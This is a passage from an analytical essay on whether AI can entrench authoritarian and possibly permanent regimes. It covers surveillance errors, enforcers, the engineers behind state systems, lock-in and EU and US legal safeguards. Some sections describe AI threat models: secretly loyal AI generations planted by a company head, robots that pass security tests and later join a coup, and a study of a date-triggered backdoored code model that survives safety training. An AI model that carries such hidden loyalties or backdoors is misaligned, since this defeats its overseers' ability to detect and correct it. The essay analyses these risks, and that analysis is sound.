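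Repeating the test clears harmless people only if each test makes different mistakes. If one program flags a woman because her brother organises protests, the next will probably flag her too, since it uses the same phone records. If the first list contains about a million harmless people and every program flags the same half of them, about 500,000 will stay on the list however many times the government repeats the test. Removing them takes new evidence, which usually means an investigation.

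AI may also make investigations cheaper. According to a 2025 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the Chinese model DeepSeek took 72 hours to trace bribes through 20 shell companies, which would have taken people three months. But a plan to protest may be harder to trace than bribes, which leave bank records, because people may discuss it only in person.

People also adapt to surveillance. They leave their phones at home or invent code words, so a program trained on the behavior of past dissidents may miss new ones. Police can treat evasion itself as suspicious, and the app in Xinjiang flagged people who gave up their smartphones. But that adds more harmless people to the list of suspects, such as pensioners who dislike smartphones.

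### Does terror need to be accurate?

A brutal enough ruler might detain everyone on the list. In the example, an organiser has a 99 percent chance of being on it and a harmless person has a 1 percent chance, so obeying is still much safer than organising. A system can therefore be very poor at picking out organisers and still be good at deterring people from organising. The calibration argument gives too little weight to this difference.

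The errors would add up, however. If the government screened everyone once a month, detained anyone it flagged even once, and made its mistakes at random, a harmless person would have an 11 percent chance of being detained within a year and 45 percent within five. Obedience would then protect only a little more than half of harmless people over five years. A ruler could avoid this by requiring several flags before an arrest, or by concentrating the errors on a minority. In Xinjiang, the broad criteria fell mainly on Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, and most of China's population had little reason to fear them.

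Iran's government recently used terror to stay in power after technology had failed to control the population. It installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its rules on covering their hair, but many went on breaking them. In January 2026, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using foreign militias and live ammunition, and soldiers firing into a crowd do not need to identify its organisers. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

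Errors should become less of a problem as AI improves, but they will remain one while people can change their behaviour and keep their plans out of the records. A brutal ruler can tolerate many of the remaining errors, but risks the backlash that researchers have found elsewhere.

### Health codes and the protests of 2022

Anastasopoulos and Lian take their main example from China's zero-COVID policy. For nearly three years, the government tried to stamp out every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns that could confine whole cities. It enforced much of this through health codes on people's phones, which could stop someone from leaving home. The authorities wanted to catch as many infections as possible, so they accepted many false positives. People whose codes wrongly turned red often got no clear explanation and had no practical way to appeal. Then, when red codes kept bank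 depositors away from Zhengzhou, people saw that officials could also change the colours for political reasons.

In October 2022, banners attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. The next month, a fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had stopped them from escaping. Protests spread to several cities, and some crowds made political demands. On 7 December, the government announced its biggest relaxation of Covid rules since the pandemic began. Officials who had spoken of a "people's war" against the virus now talked about self-care. Meanwhile, the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters and censored discussion of the protests.

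Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for a cycle in which a government tightens its controls, provokes anger and abruptly loosens them. They argue that a system built to identify individuals worked poorly against a crowd that shared a grievance.

The protests are good evidence that people rebel when obeying does not protect them. They are weaker evidence about AI's errors, because the health codes were designed to track a virus rather than dissent, and lockdowns confined healthy people deliberately. The policy was also straining the economy and local governments, so the protests may only have hastened its end. The government gave up the policy but stayed firmly in power, and it pursued protesters after the crowds had gone home. AI is well suited to helping with that, because identifying people from recordings and phone data is among the tasks it does best.

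### What frightened people hide

In late 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu gave a speech in Bucharest to a crowd that his own officials had assembled. He seems to have expected applause, but the crowd jeered, and he was executed four days later.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called Ceaușescu's problem the dictator's dilemma. In a 1998 book, he argued that people who fear a ruler will not tell him what they think. The more he frightens them, the less he knows about his popularity, and so the more reason he has to feel insecure.

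Gehlbach and colleagues turned this into a model. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, but neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both can see how people behave in public. If the ruler is popular, people always cheer. If he is unpopular, they still cheer with probability q, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive. When both sides see a cheering crowd, they put the chance that he is really popular at

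p / (p + (1 − p) × q),

where p is the chance they gave it beforehand. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces, which costs him something but guarantees his survival. The opposition sees his decision and chooses whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised.

Suppose p is 30 percent, and the opposition will challenge a ruler who has not mobilised unless it is at least 60 percent sure that he is popular. The result depends on how repressive the regime is:

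- **Mild repression.** If q is 20 percent, a cheering crowd raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 68 percent. The opposition does nothing, so he is safe without mobilising.
- **Moderate repression.** If q is 50 percent, the chance is only 46 percent, so the opposition will challenge him if he does not mobilise. If mobilising would cost 60 percent of what power is worth to him, he does better to take the risk. He then falls more than half the time.
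- **Severe repression.** If q is 90 percent, cheering tells both sides very little, and the chance is 32 percent. But his security forces are now large and ready, so mobilising might cost only 20 percent of what power is worth. He mobilises and survives.

Wintrobe was therefore right about the moderate case, but the most repressive ruler can be secure without knowing what anyone thinks, as long as he treats every cheering crowd as a possible revolt. A ruler can also protect himself by holding a managed election. In the moderate example, an election that an unpopular ruler would lose 43 percent of the time is just believable enough to deter the opposition when he wins. Holding it raises his chance of survival from 46 to 77 percent.

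AI could help a ruler in this model by making mobilisation easier, which would move him towards the severe case. The model also assumes that he knows no more than the opposition, and AI could make that assumption false. A ruler who could read everyone's private messages might learn that he was unpopular while his opponents were still unsure.

A ruler would learn less if people were afraid to complain even in private. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested whether this kind of silence also weakens the AI that censors use, in an experiment described in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023). Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and used a Chinese social media company's model to score how politically sensitive they were. AI censored less accurately when its training data came from a more heavily censored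 environment, and giving it more of the same data hardly helped. Yang's abstract, reproduced in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, adds that accuracy fell further during crises, when people began to write what they thought.

The program became much better at recognising dangerous language when Yang added uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter. This gives dictatorships a reason to value free discussion abroad, but it also suggests that they could solve much of the problem with large language models. These models learn from text across the internet, including many of the opinions that Chinese censors delete at home. Yang maintains that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough. His argument is strongest for crises, because a good model can recognise a complaint in almost any wording but cannot detect one that nobody has yet dared to make.

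People may also not know what they would do until they see others act. Gehlbach and colleagues cite an argument from research on East Germany that people understood how widespread discontent was only after the crowds had come out. If the point at which people would join a protest depends on events that have not happened, a government cannot reliably find it by reading every message in the country. Nandong writes in *State surveillance and collective dissent* that surveillance frightens citizens but can also stimulate dissent when they have access to public information.

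Officials also hide things from their rulers. Harari, who now warns that an AI could manipulate a dictator, argued in 2018 that AI might turn a dictatorship's concentration of information from a handicap into an advantage. Farrell answers that officials will falsify any figure that affects their careers, and that a program trained on false figures will repeat the falsehoods. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) link repression and the demand for loyalty to major policy mistakes, and give the invasion as an example.

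AI could catch some of these lies by comparing an official's report with satellite images or bank records. It would help less if the ruler punished people for bringing bad news, since his staff could soften the AI's findings before he saw them. This objection depends less than any of the others on how good AI is. But a ruler can last a long time without knowing what people think. Ceaușescu had been in power for 24 years when the crowd jeered.

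### Police who look away

Rulers depend on police, soldiers, officials and informers to carry out their orders, and better information about dissidents does not make these enforcers more obedient. As Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, "seeing is not enforcing". Enforcers can shirk, disobey or change sides. The Romanian army, for example, stopped defending Ceaușescu the day after his speech. Lian expects enforcers to create new problems for rulers who use AI.

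These costs tend to rise when the ruler can least afford them. Gehlbach and colleagues describe research on a "punisher's dilemma", in which enforcers want more pay when the regime is under greater threat. If people suspect the ruler cannot pay enough, they may stop believing his threats. More surveillance can also exhaust enforcers, as in Xinjiang, where tired officials faked their checks even though an app scored their work.

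Nagawa (2026) raises the opposite worry in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, arguing that leaders can already use AI to find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. Civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they do or believe. A tax official might, for example, delay or leak an order to investigate an opposition newspaper. But governments now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records that used to sit in separate systems.

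Enforcers are also much easier to watch than a whole population. In a country of 100 million, a force proportionally as large as the Stasi would have about 1.34 million staff and informers. At the prices used earlier, a cheap language model could read transcripts of everything they said for about $1 million a year, not counting the cost of transcription. Many would already carry government phones. A test that was wrong 1 percent of the time would flag about 13,000 loyal enforcers, few enough for an internal security department to investigate.

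This kind of monitoring could stop a mutiny before it began. A soldier who does not want to shoot protesters has much the same coordination problem as the protesters, because refusing alone may mean a court martial, while refusing with the whole regiment may be safe. If soldiers know AI reads their messages, they may never find out how many of their comrades feel the same way.

Lian and Nagawa are probably both right, about different kinds of disobedience. AI can detect a leak or a refusal fairly well. It is less likely to detect a policeman who knocks on a door, asks two lazy questions and reports that all is well. Somebody also has to punish the disloyal policeman, although a small unit of well-paid loyalists might be enough. Human enforcers will remain an obstacle as long as rulers need them, but better AI could weaken this obstacle more directly than any other. It would largely disappear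 if machines could do the enforcing, which the next section discusses.

### The engineers behind the machines

A ruler who distrusts his enforcers can use AI to watch or replace them. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier examined both options in a *Foreign Affairs* article. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) explains that dictators have usually preferred loyal mediocrities to talented people who might overthrow them. AI seems to offer them competent help without that danger.

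China's experience with an anti-corruption system called Zero Trust shows how officials can resist being watched. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019, in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, that the system could search more than 150 government databases for signs such as a sudden rise in an official's savings or a relative's bid for a public contract. It alerted the authorities when the estimated chance of corruption passed a set level. From 2012 it helped to catch 8,721 officials. Most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment, but some went to prison.

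The system's developers expected opposition, so they tried it in only 30 counties and cities, mostly poor and remote ones. Officials did not want to hand over their data and questioned whether a computer had any legal right to it. At least three local governments switched the system off. An inspector who still used it spoke of "enormous pressure". The researchers saw little hope of extending it to the whole country.

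The officials only delayed the use of AI to monitor them. In January 2025, inspectors in Zhejiang province detained an administrator after AI flagged possible misconduct in public tenders, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. A year later, China's top anti-corruption body again called for more digital supervision of officials, according to Yang Zekun's *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (2026) in the state-run China Daily. Local officials can defeat an experiment in a few poor counties more easily than a campaign that has Xi Jinping's support.

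Replacing officials with AI would leave nobody to resist. Gunitsky quotes Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, who was pleased that some of its presenters were not real people: "These anchors don't need a salary or insurance." Such presenters also can't protest on air, as one Russian television employee did in 2022 by interrupting the news with an anti-war sign. In 2025 a Russian minister said AI could replace about half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Neither has happened yet. Generals may also object to being replaced. China's military newspaper has long assured its readers that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks the newspaper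 may no longer be able to keep that promise.

Gunitsky and Schneier argue that a ruler who automated his state would come to depend on the engineers who ran it, whom they call "digital praetorians" after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes chose new ones. The ruler could not judge the engineers' work, but they would influence which threats he heard about and whom the police arrested. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched his men towards Moscow in June 2023, Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. In a future revolt, engineers who had made a deal with the rebels could delay alerts to the ruler by a few hours. They might also give the AI systems secret loyalties long before any revolt. Forethought warns that such loyalties are possible and hard to detect.

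When many programmers left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, the government let technology workers defer military service, exempted their companies from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. Gunitsky argues that a regime has to look after technology workers as a group because it cannot know which few engineers it will need.

Most dictatorships also cannot build the most advanced AI themselves, which exposes them to the foreign cut-offs that Pan warned about. OpenAI and Oracle, both American, will operate the huge data centre meant to support the Emirates' plans. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company switched both models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

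A ruler can reduce his dependence on engineers and foreign companies. He could divide the work between rival teams, much as dictators have long divided their security services, and use one AI system to check another. He could also run a publicly released Chinese model on his own computers. It might be less capable than the best American systems, but no foreign company could switch it off. Foreign help can even be an advantage, because outsiders have less chance of taking power for themselves. Gunitsky notes that Byzantine emperors used foreign guards for this reason, and that in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts.

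The ruler's dependence on engineers will probably grow before it shrinks, because each job that passes from an official to a machine gives more influence to the people who maintain the machine. It would end only if AI could maintain itself. Gunitsky doubts that this will happen in the foreseeable future, although a prominent AI researcher he spoke to expected it soon. If it did, the ruler would depend on the AI instead, and the AI might have goals of its own.

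Disloyal engineers might help replace a dictator without freeing anyone else. When the Praetorian Guard abandoned Nero in AD 68, it backed a rival, who became the next emperor. A rival who won over the engineers in a modern dictatorship would take over its cameras and files along with the government.

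## Could such a regime become permanent?

People who live under a dictatorship can usually hope to outlive it. They would have no such hope under stable totalitarianism, which would last for centuries or longer. No government has ever achieved this. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, AI might make it possible, either worldwide or in one large country. Unlike a worldwide regime, a regime in one country would have to survive alongside neighbours that may be richer, freer or better armed.

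### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan distinguishes totalitarian governments, which try to remake how people live and think, from ordinary authoritarian ones, which have often lasted a long time.

Nazi Germany fell after 12 years because foreign armies conquered it. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life if he had avoided war. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and later leaders softened their systems. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work largely for themselves. Gorbachev, who took over the Soviet Union in 1985, began moderate reforms but lost control of them, and the country broke up in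 1991.

Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of their people starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good, so economic failure does not explain its timing. Caplan argues that senior officials lost faith in the system after seeing that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep its future leaders from losing faith by cutting off contact with the outside world, but it would then miss foreign ideas and fall behind, until its rivals could remove it at little risk to themselves.

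North Korea does not fit this argument well. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, even though neighboring South Korea is far richer. Nuclear weapons and Chinese support help explain why nobody has removed the regime, so a backward regime may be safe if invading it would be too dangerous. Caplan also admits that there are few cases to learn from, since the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell together and count as roughly one. He may also give too little credit to the protesters of 1989. Gorbachev's reforms made Soviet military intervention less likely, but people in Leipzig and Bucharest still had to protest in the streets.

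80,000 Hours lists much the same causes of collapse: outside rivals, internal resistance and succession. A state with far better AI than its rivals might conquer them, or threaten them until they gave in. Surveillance and automated weapons could break up resistance before it grew, and an AI system could keep running the state after the dictator died. The steps a regime would need to take against each cause depend on how much of the world it rules.

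| Cause of collapse | To last in one country | To last worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Outside rivals | Deter or keep up with every other state | Absorb every other state, then prevent any from breaking away |
| Internal resistance | Put down any revolt at home | Put down any revolt anywhere |
| Succession and loss of belief | Keep new leaders loyal although they can see freer countries | Keep new leaders loyal when no freer country exists |

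Caplan would not expect better surveillance of the public to make such a regime much more likely to last. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept a whole country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater danger to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, and in 2008 Caplan thought it might take brain scans or genetic tests to find them. AI that reads officials' messages could now find some of them. It would still struggle to identify an ambitious future reformer who kept his doubts to himself for thirty years.

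### How small the yearly risk must be

A government with a 2 percent chance of falling each year sounds secure. Its chance of surviving for t years is 0.98 multiplied by itself t times, which drops to one half after about 34 years. It has a 13 percent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 600 million of lasting 1,000 years. For even odds of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly chance of falling, p, must satisfy

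(1 − p)^1000 = 0.5,

which gives a p of about 0.07 percent. The regime would have to cut its yearly risk to about one twenty-ninth of what it was.

AI could not make a regime permanent by removing only some of the causes of collapse. Suppose a regime has a 2 percent chance of falling each year, with outside rivals accounting for 0.5 points, revolts for 0.5 and succession crises for 1. If AI ended revolts and succession crises in that country, a yearly risk of 0.5 percent would remain. The regime would then have even odds of lasting about 138 years, but less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 1,000. Several generations would live under it, which would be a catastrophe even though the regime was not permanent.

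This arithmetic assumes the risk stays the same every year. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a ruler could use each period of safety to prepare for a longer one, so that ten secure years lead to another 20, and those to another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the yearly risk is 2 percent for the first 20 years and then halves every 20 years, the regime has about a 45 percent chance of never falling.

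That result holds only if the risk keeps falling. If it stopped falling at 0.5 percent, the regime would almost certainly end eventually. Stalin and Mao also had decades to secure their systems, but their successors relaxed control. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on something that earlier rulers lacked, such as enforcers or successors who never change their minds.

### Weapons that do not refuse orders

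In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. A special forces unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Amodei argues that this kind of reluctance limits every current autocracy but would not limit one with powerful enough AI.

The weapons that worry Amodei most are swarms of millions or even billions of armed drones, each controlled by onboard AI and coordinated by a more powerful AI. The drones used in Ukraine when he wrote were not fully autonomous. He later made a more modest claim in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that professionally trained people are more likely than a drone army to object to an illegal order.

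The modest version is easier to defend, because people's refusal to carry out orders often fails to stop a ruler. Refusal protects the public only when it spreads faster than the ruler can replace those who refuse. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities jailed him, other officers took his place, and the army killed at least hundreds of people.

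Amodei's main fear about these weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". Suppose an order to fire on a crowd must pass through ten officers, each with a 20 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is only about 11 percent. If automation cut the chain to two people, it would be 64 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real officers influence one another and can be afraid to refuse, but automation could make atrocities more likely in this way even if the people who remained were no crueller than before.

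A ruler also needs people outside the military to run the state, and Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups describes how AI systems built to obey the ruler could take over their work too. A president might press the armed forces to adopt systems that put his commands above the law. The military could accept them without proper safeguards in a rush to compete with other countries.

The plotters might also work in secret. The head of an AI company could tell its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would then help design later ones, so a few compromised systems could produce a whole workforce of disloyal AI systems without anyone else knowing. Military robots with this loyalty might pass every security test and join a coup only after the army had deployed them. Or a few officials might keep the best AI for themselves and use its advice on strategy,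 hacking and persuasion to gain power until they could take full control.

Nobody has staged a coup like this, but hidden behaviour in AI is possible. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training a model to react to a date is much simpler than keeping several generations of models loyal to one person, and the plotters would need more reliable control over AI than developers have today.

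If the new rulers succeeded, they could be unusually safe from betrayal by their own supporters. Human supporters can waver, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI. The rulers would still need engineers until AI could maintain itself. Loyal machines would prevent a mutiny but would not stop a stronger country from invading.

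### Could AI preserve a ruler's aims after death?

A ruler with a perfectly obedient army will still grow old. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. That implies most dictators lose power in some other way. Stalin and Mao were exceptions because they had already dealt with their rivals. Death would likewise be the main obstacle to permanent rule for a ruler whose machines prevented coups and revolts.

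Finnveden and colleagues consider a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argue that if most of the world's military and economic powers agreed to set up an institution run by AGI and let it defend itself, the institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years.

To become permanent, such a regime would need a record of its founder's aims that could settle questions the founder never considered. People can reinterpret a written constitution, but an AI that knew the founder's aims in detail could rule on each new case. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

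Keeping the copies identical is the easy part. Suppose any given point in a stored file has a one in a million chance of an error each year. If the regime keeps three copies, compares them every year and restores the majority version, an error will survive at that point only if two copies fail there in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a trillion each year. Storing the copies in different places would keep a single fire or bomb from destroying them all.

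Giving the AI the right aims to begin with is much harder, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. Failing at this would not necessarily free anyone. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if people kept building stronger AI without solving this problem, misaligned AI might rule instead.

An AI that started with the founder's aims could also drift away from them. To run a country it would have to keep learning, about new weapons or new kinds of dissent, and what it learned might change its aims, as it can in people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways the regime could prevent this. It could keep the original AI unchanged and start a fresh copy to decide each important question. It could brief several copies differently and let them vote, and it could frequently reset the AIs that do routine work. If certain ideas kept changing the AI's aims, the regime could hide those ideas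 from it, or even end philosophy and the development of new technology.

These remedies have weaknesses. Voting, like repeated screening for dissidents, corrects only independent mistakes, so it would not help if one argument would persuade every copy. A fresh copy would know only what its briefers told it about the previous century, which would give the briefers some of the influence that officials have over a badly informed dictator. Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that AI could store a ruler's aims or defend a dominant regime than that it would stay faithful. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift.

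Halting all change would be the safest remedy for drift, but also the hardest for a single country to sustain. A country that banned research would become weaker than its neighbours within decades, whereas a world government could ban it for 1,000 years without falling behind anyone. To stay competitive, a national regime would have to let its AI keep learning and so accept some risk of drift.

Even a world government might need to change human nature to become permanent. In *Weak point in most important century lock in*, Karnofsky (2021) writes that stability could last billions of years if enough of society were digital, including people who existed as software. MacAskill expects a lasting dictatorship to design its subjects, human or digital, to support it. Caplan similarly suggested that drugs or genetic engineering could make people docile. Such a regime would not need to rule through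 fear, because nobody would want to resist. Fear might matter mainly before the regime had this technology.

### Could one state dominate the world?

Amodei compares a country that is three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He expects each generation of AI to help design the next, so a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up. An autocracy with that lead might be able to take over the world.

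Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subdue the rest. Caplan replied in 2008 that modern communications would spread any breakthrough too quickly for that. This is a good reason to expect ideas and software to spread, but advanced chips need factories that take years to build, and Amodei says China is several years behind the United States in making them in quantity. Caplan's reply is therefore weaker if computing power decides which country leads.

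A country with a lead in AI would also need the will to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Today several countries could answer an invasion with a nuclear strike. Amodei fears that powerful AI might find their submarines, disable the satellites that warn of an attack or manipulate the people who operate the weapons, though he accepts that deterrence may still hold. An attacker would need these methods to work almost perfectly, because a few surviving missiles could destroy its largest cities. He also suggests that surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense.

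Countries could also create a world government voluntarily. Caplan thought they might unite gradually, as European countries had begun to do, to deal with dangers such as climate change or terrorism. A totalitarian movement could then capture the world government. Such a movement could also capture international bodies with the power to stop the misuse of AI, which 80,000 Hours says may be necessary despite this risk. Caplan saw world government as centuries away, and Britain has since left the European Union.

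A totalitarian world government would be harder to establish than a national one but easier to maintain. Its officials would have no freer country to envy, and no rival state could invade if it stagnated.

There could also be several tyrannies instead of one, as in the Orwellian future that Amodei fears. Caplan argues that they might last because elites would see the same misery everywhere, so foreign comparisons would not weaken their faith, and permanent enemies would help sustain their enthusiasm. Each regime would only have to keep pace with rivals that were also stagnating. MacAskill adds that such a balance could hold if defence remained much easier than attack. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage too, but attackers eventually overcame it.

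This arrangement also requires every free country to disappear. If one survived, officials elsewhere could compare their own system with it. Caplan thought the greatest danger to the tyrannies would be a breakaway state that liberalised and made the others look bad.

80,000 Hours thinks totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future if totalitarians take over one very powerful country. They would not need to conquer other countries, and they could buy, copy or steal the technology instead of inventing it. If their nuclear weapons kept invaders out and their machines kept order, foreign rivals would be much less dangerous to them than to Hitler. But the example of other countries could still lead their successors to doubt the regime's beliefs, unless an AI held power and stayed faithful to those beliefs.

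### Do citizens gain from the same tools?

Amodei argues that a balance of power between countries would not protect the people inside them, because those people would not have powerful AI of their own. The political scientist Rory Truex similarly worried that the Chinese government had "invented its way out of the problem of revolution". When he asked Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan about this, both thought it was too early to say which side would gain more.

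Social media helped protesters coordinate, and Pan recalled that people called it a liberation technology around the time of the Arab Spring, but governments learned to use it too. Roberts described a contest in which people learn to evade surveillance and the government watches them more closely in response, which angers some of them. A permanent regime would have to keep winning that contest for centuries.

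Roberts also thinks AI could do some of the work of the independent organisations that China has largely crushed. One person might use it to search millions of government documents for signs of corruption or evidence to use in court against a local government. That once took a staff and an office, which the police could raid. A downloaded model on a home computer would be harder for them to find, though much weaker than the models the government could run in its data centres.

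Evidence of corruption helps citizens only if somebody with power acts on it. A judge might rule against a local official, or a national leader might punish him to calm the public, as happened after the misuse of health codes in Zhengzhou. Soldiers who learn that their commanders are thieves may be less willing to shoot for them. If machines that obeyed only the ruler replaced the judges and soldiers, citizens would have less to gain from exposing corruption.

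## What laws and company rules stand in the way?

Judges, soldiers and officials can restrain a ruler only while he needs them, so safeguards against the use of AI to control people have to work before machines take over those jobs. Lawmakers and companies wrote the current rules mostly to guard against criminals, careless firms or foreign powers. The rules are weaker when the government is the danger, because it enforces the law, grants the exceptions and is often the companies' customer.

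| Safeguard | What it could block | Who enforces it | How a hostile government could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Identifying, scoring and manipulating people | National regulators, courts, the European Commission | Claim that national security is at stake |
| EU code of practice | Releasing highly manipulative models without precautions | The Commission's AI Office | Commission its own model for security work |
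| US surveillance law | Collecting private data | Courts | Buy the data |
| Company usage policies | Using AI to analyse the data | The company | Change supplier, or punish the company |
| Training models to refuse | Carrying out orders | The developer | Retrain the model or use another |

### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, and the original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to the law firm Freshfields, this harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. European Commission guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. A chatbot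 that gradually convinced people their president was competent might also escape it, because a regulator would struggle to show who had suffered significant harm.

The EU AI Act bans social scoring, meaning software that rates people over time by their behaviour or personality, when the rating leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated part of life or out of proportion to what the person did. Refusing train tickets to people whose posts seemed disloyal would almost certainly break this ban. But the Act regulates AI, so it would not cover officials who changed people's health codes by hand, as they did in Zhengzhou.

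Other bans cover building facial recognition databases by copying pictures in bulk from the internet, and using people's faces or other biometric data to infer their political opinions. The second ban does not cover inferring those opinions from people's messages.

Police may run live facial recognition in public places only to look for missing people and trafficking victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

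The Act does let police run recorded footage through the same software later, under stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment did not roll back any rules already in force and added two bans. For someone deciding whether to join a protest, the delay matters more than the live ban, because being identified a week later is frightening enough.

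In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Critics said the law broke the EU's AI Act. More than 100,000 people still marched in Budapest that June. The police later said they would not penalise those who took part, probably more because of the size of the crowd than because of the Act.

National regulators enforce most of the bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, and the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The 2026 amendment gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, written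 before August 2026, reported no formal enforcement actions over prohibited practices.

### Should manipulation have a danger threshold?

The bans apply to particular uses of AI, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers the models themselves. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most advanced models must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Companies that sign the code must test for this risk, decide in advance how much of it they will accept, and report to the AI Office.

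Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's underlying duties, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that fail to meet them.

The three leading American developers treat manipulation differently in their own safety frameworks, the documents that say which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection:

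- **Google DeepMind** added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale.
- **OpenAI** went the other way. Its first framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. In April 2025 it dropped the category and left the problem to its usage rules, the training of its models and its investigations of misuse.
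- **Anthropic** set no threshold for persuasion in its 2024 policy, saying that the ability was not yet well enough understood. It relies instead on training Claude not to manipulate people and on forbidding customers to use it that way.

The evidence on persuasion partly supports each company. One open conversation can shift opinions a good deal, but eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed them, so it is hard to say which test result should count as dangerous. A threshold would also miss part of the danger from governments. A state that silenced its rivals and made citizens talk to its chatbot could have a lot of influence even with a model well below Google DeepMind's threshold.

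Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. But the law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons or cyberattacks, so making a population too frightened to speak would not count.

### The data that American agencies can buy

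In the United States, the main legal barrier applies when the government collects data, the first stage of surveillance. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past phone locations from a phone company.

Agencies have got round this by buying similar data from brokers, who get it from ordinary phone apps. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think *Carpenter* applied to data it bought. Its staff had searched such data for Americans' phone locations five times in two and a half years. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not pass it.

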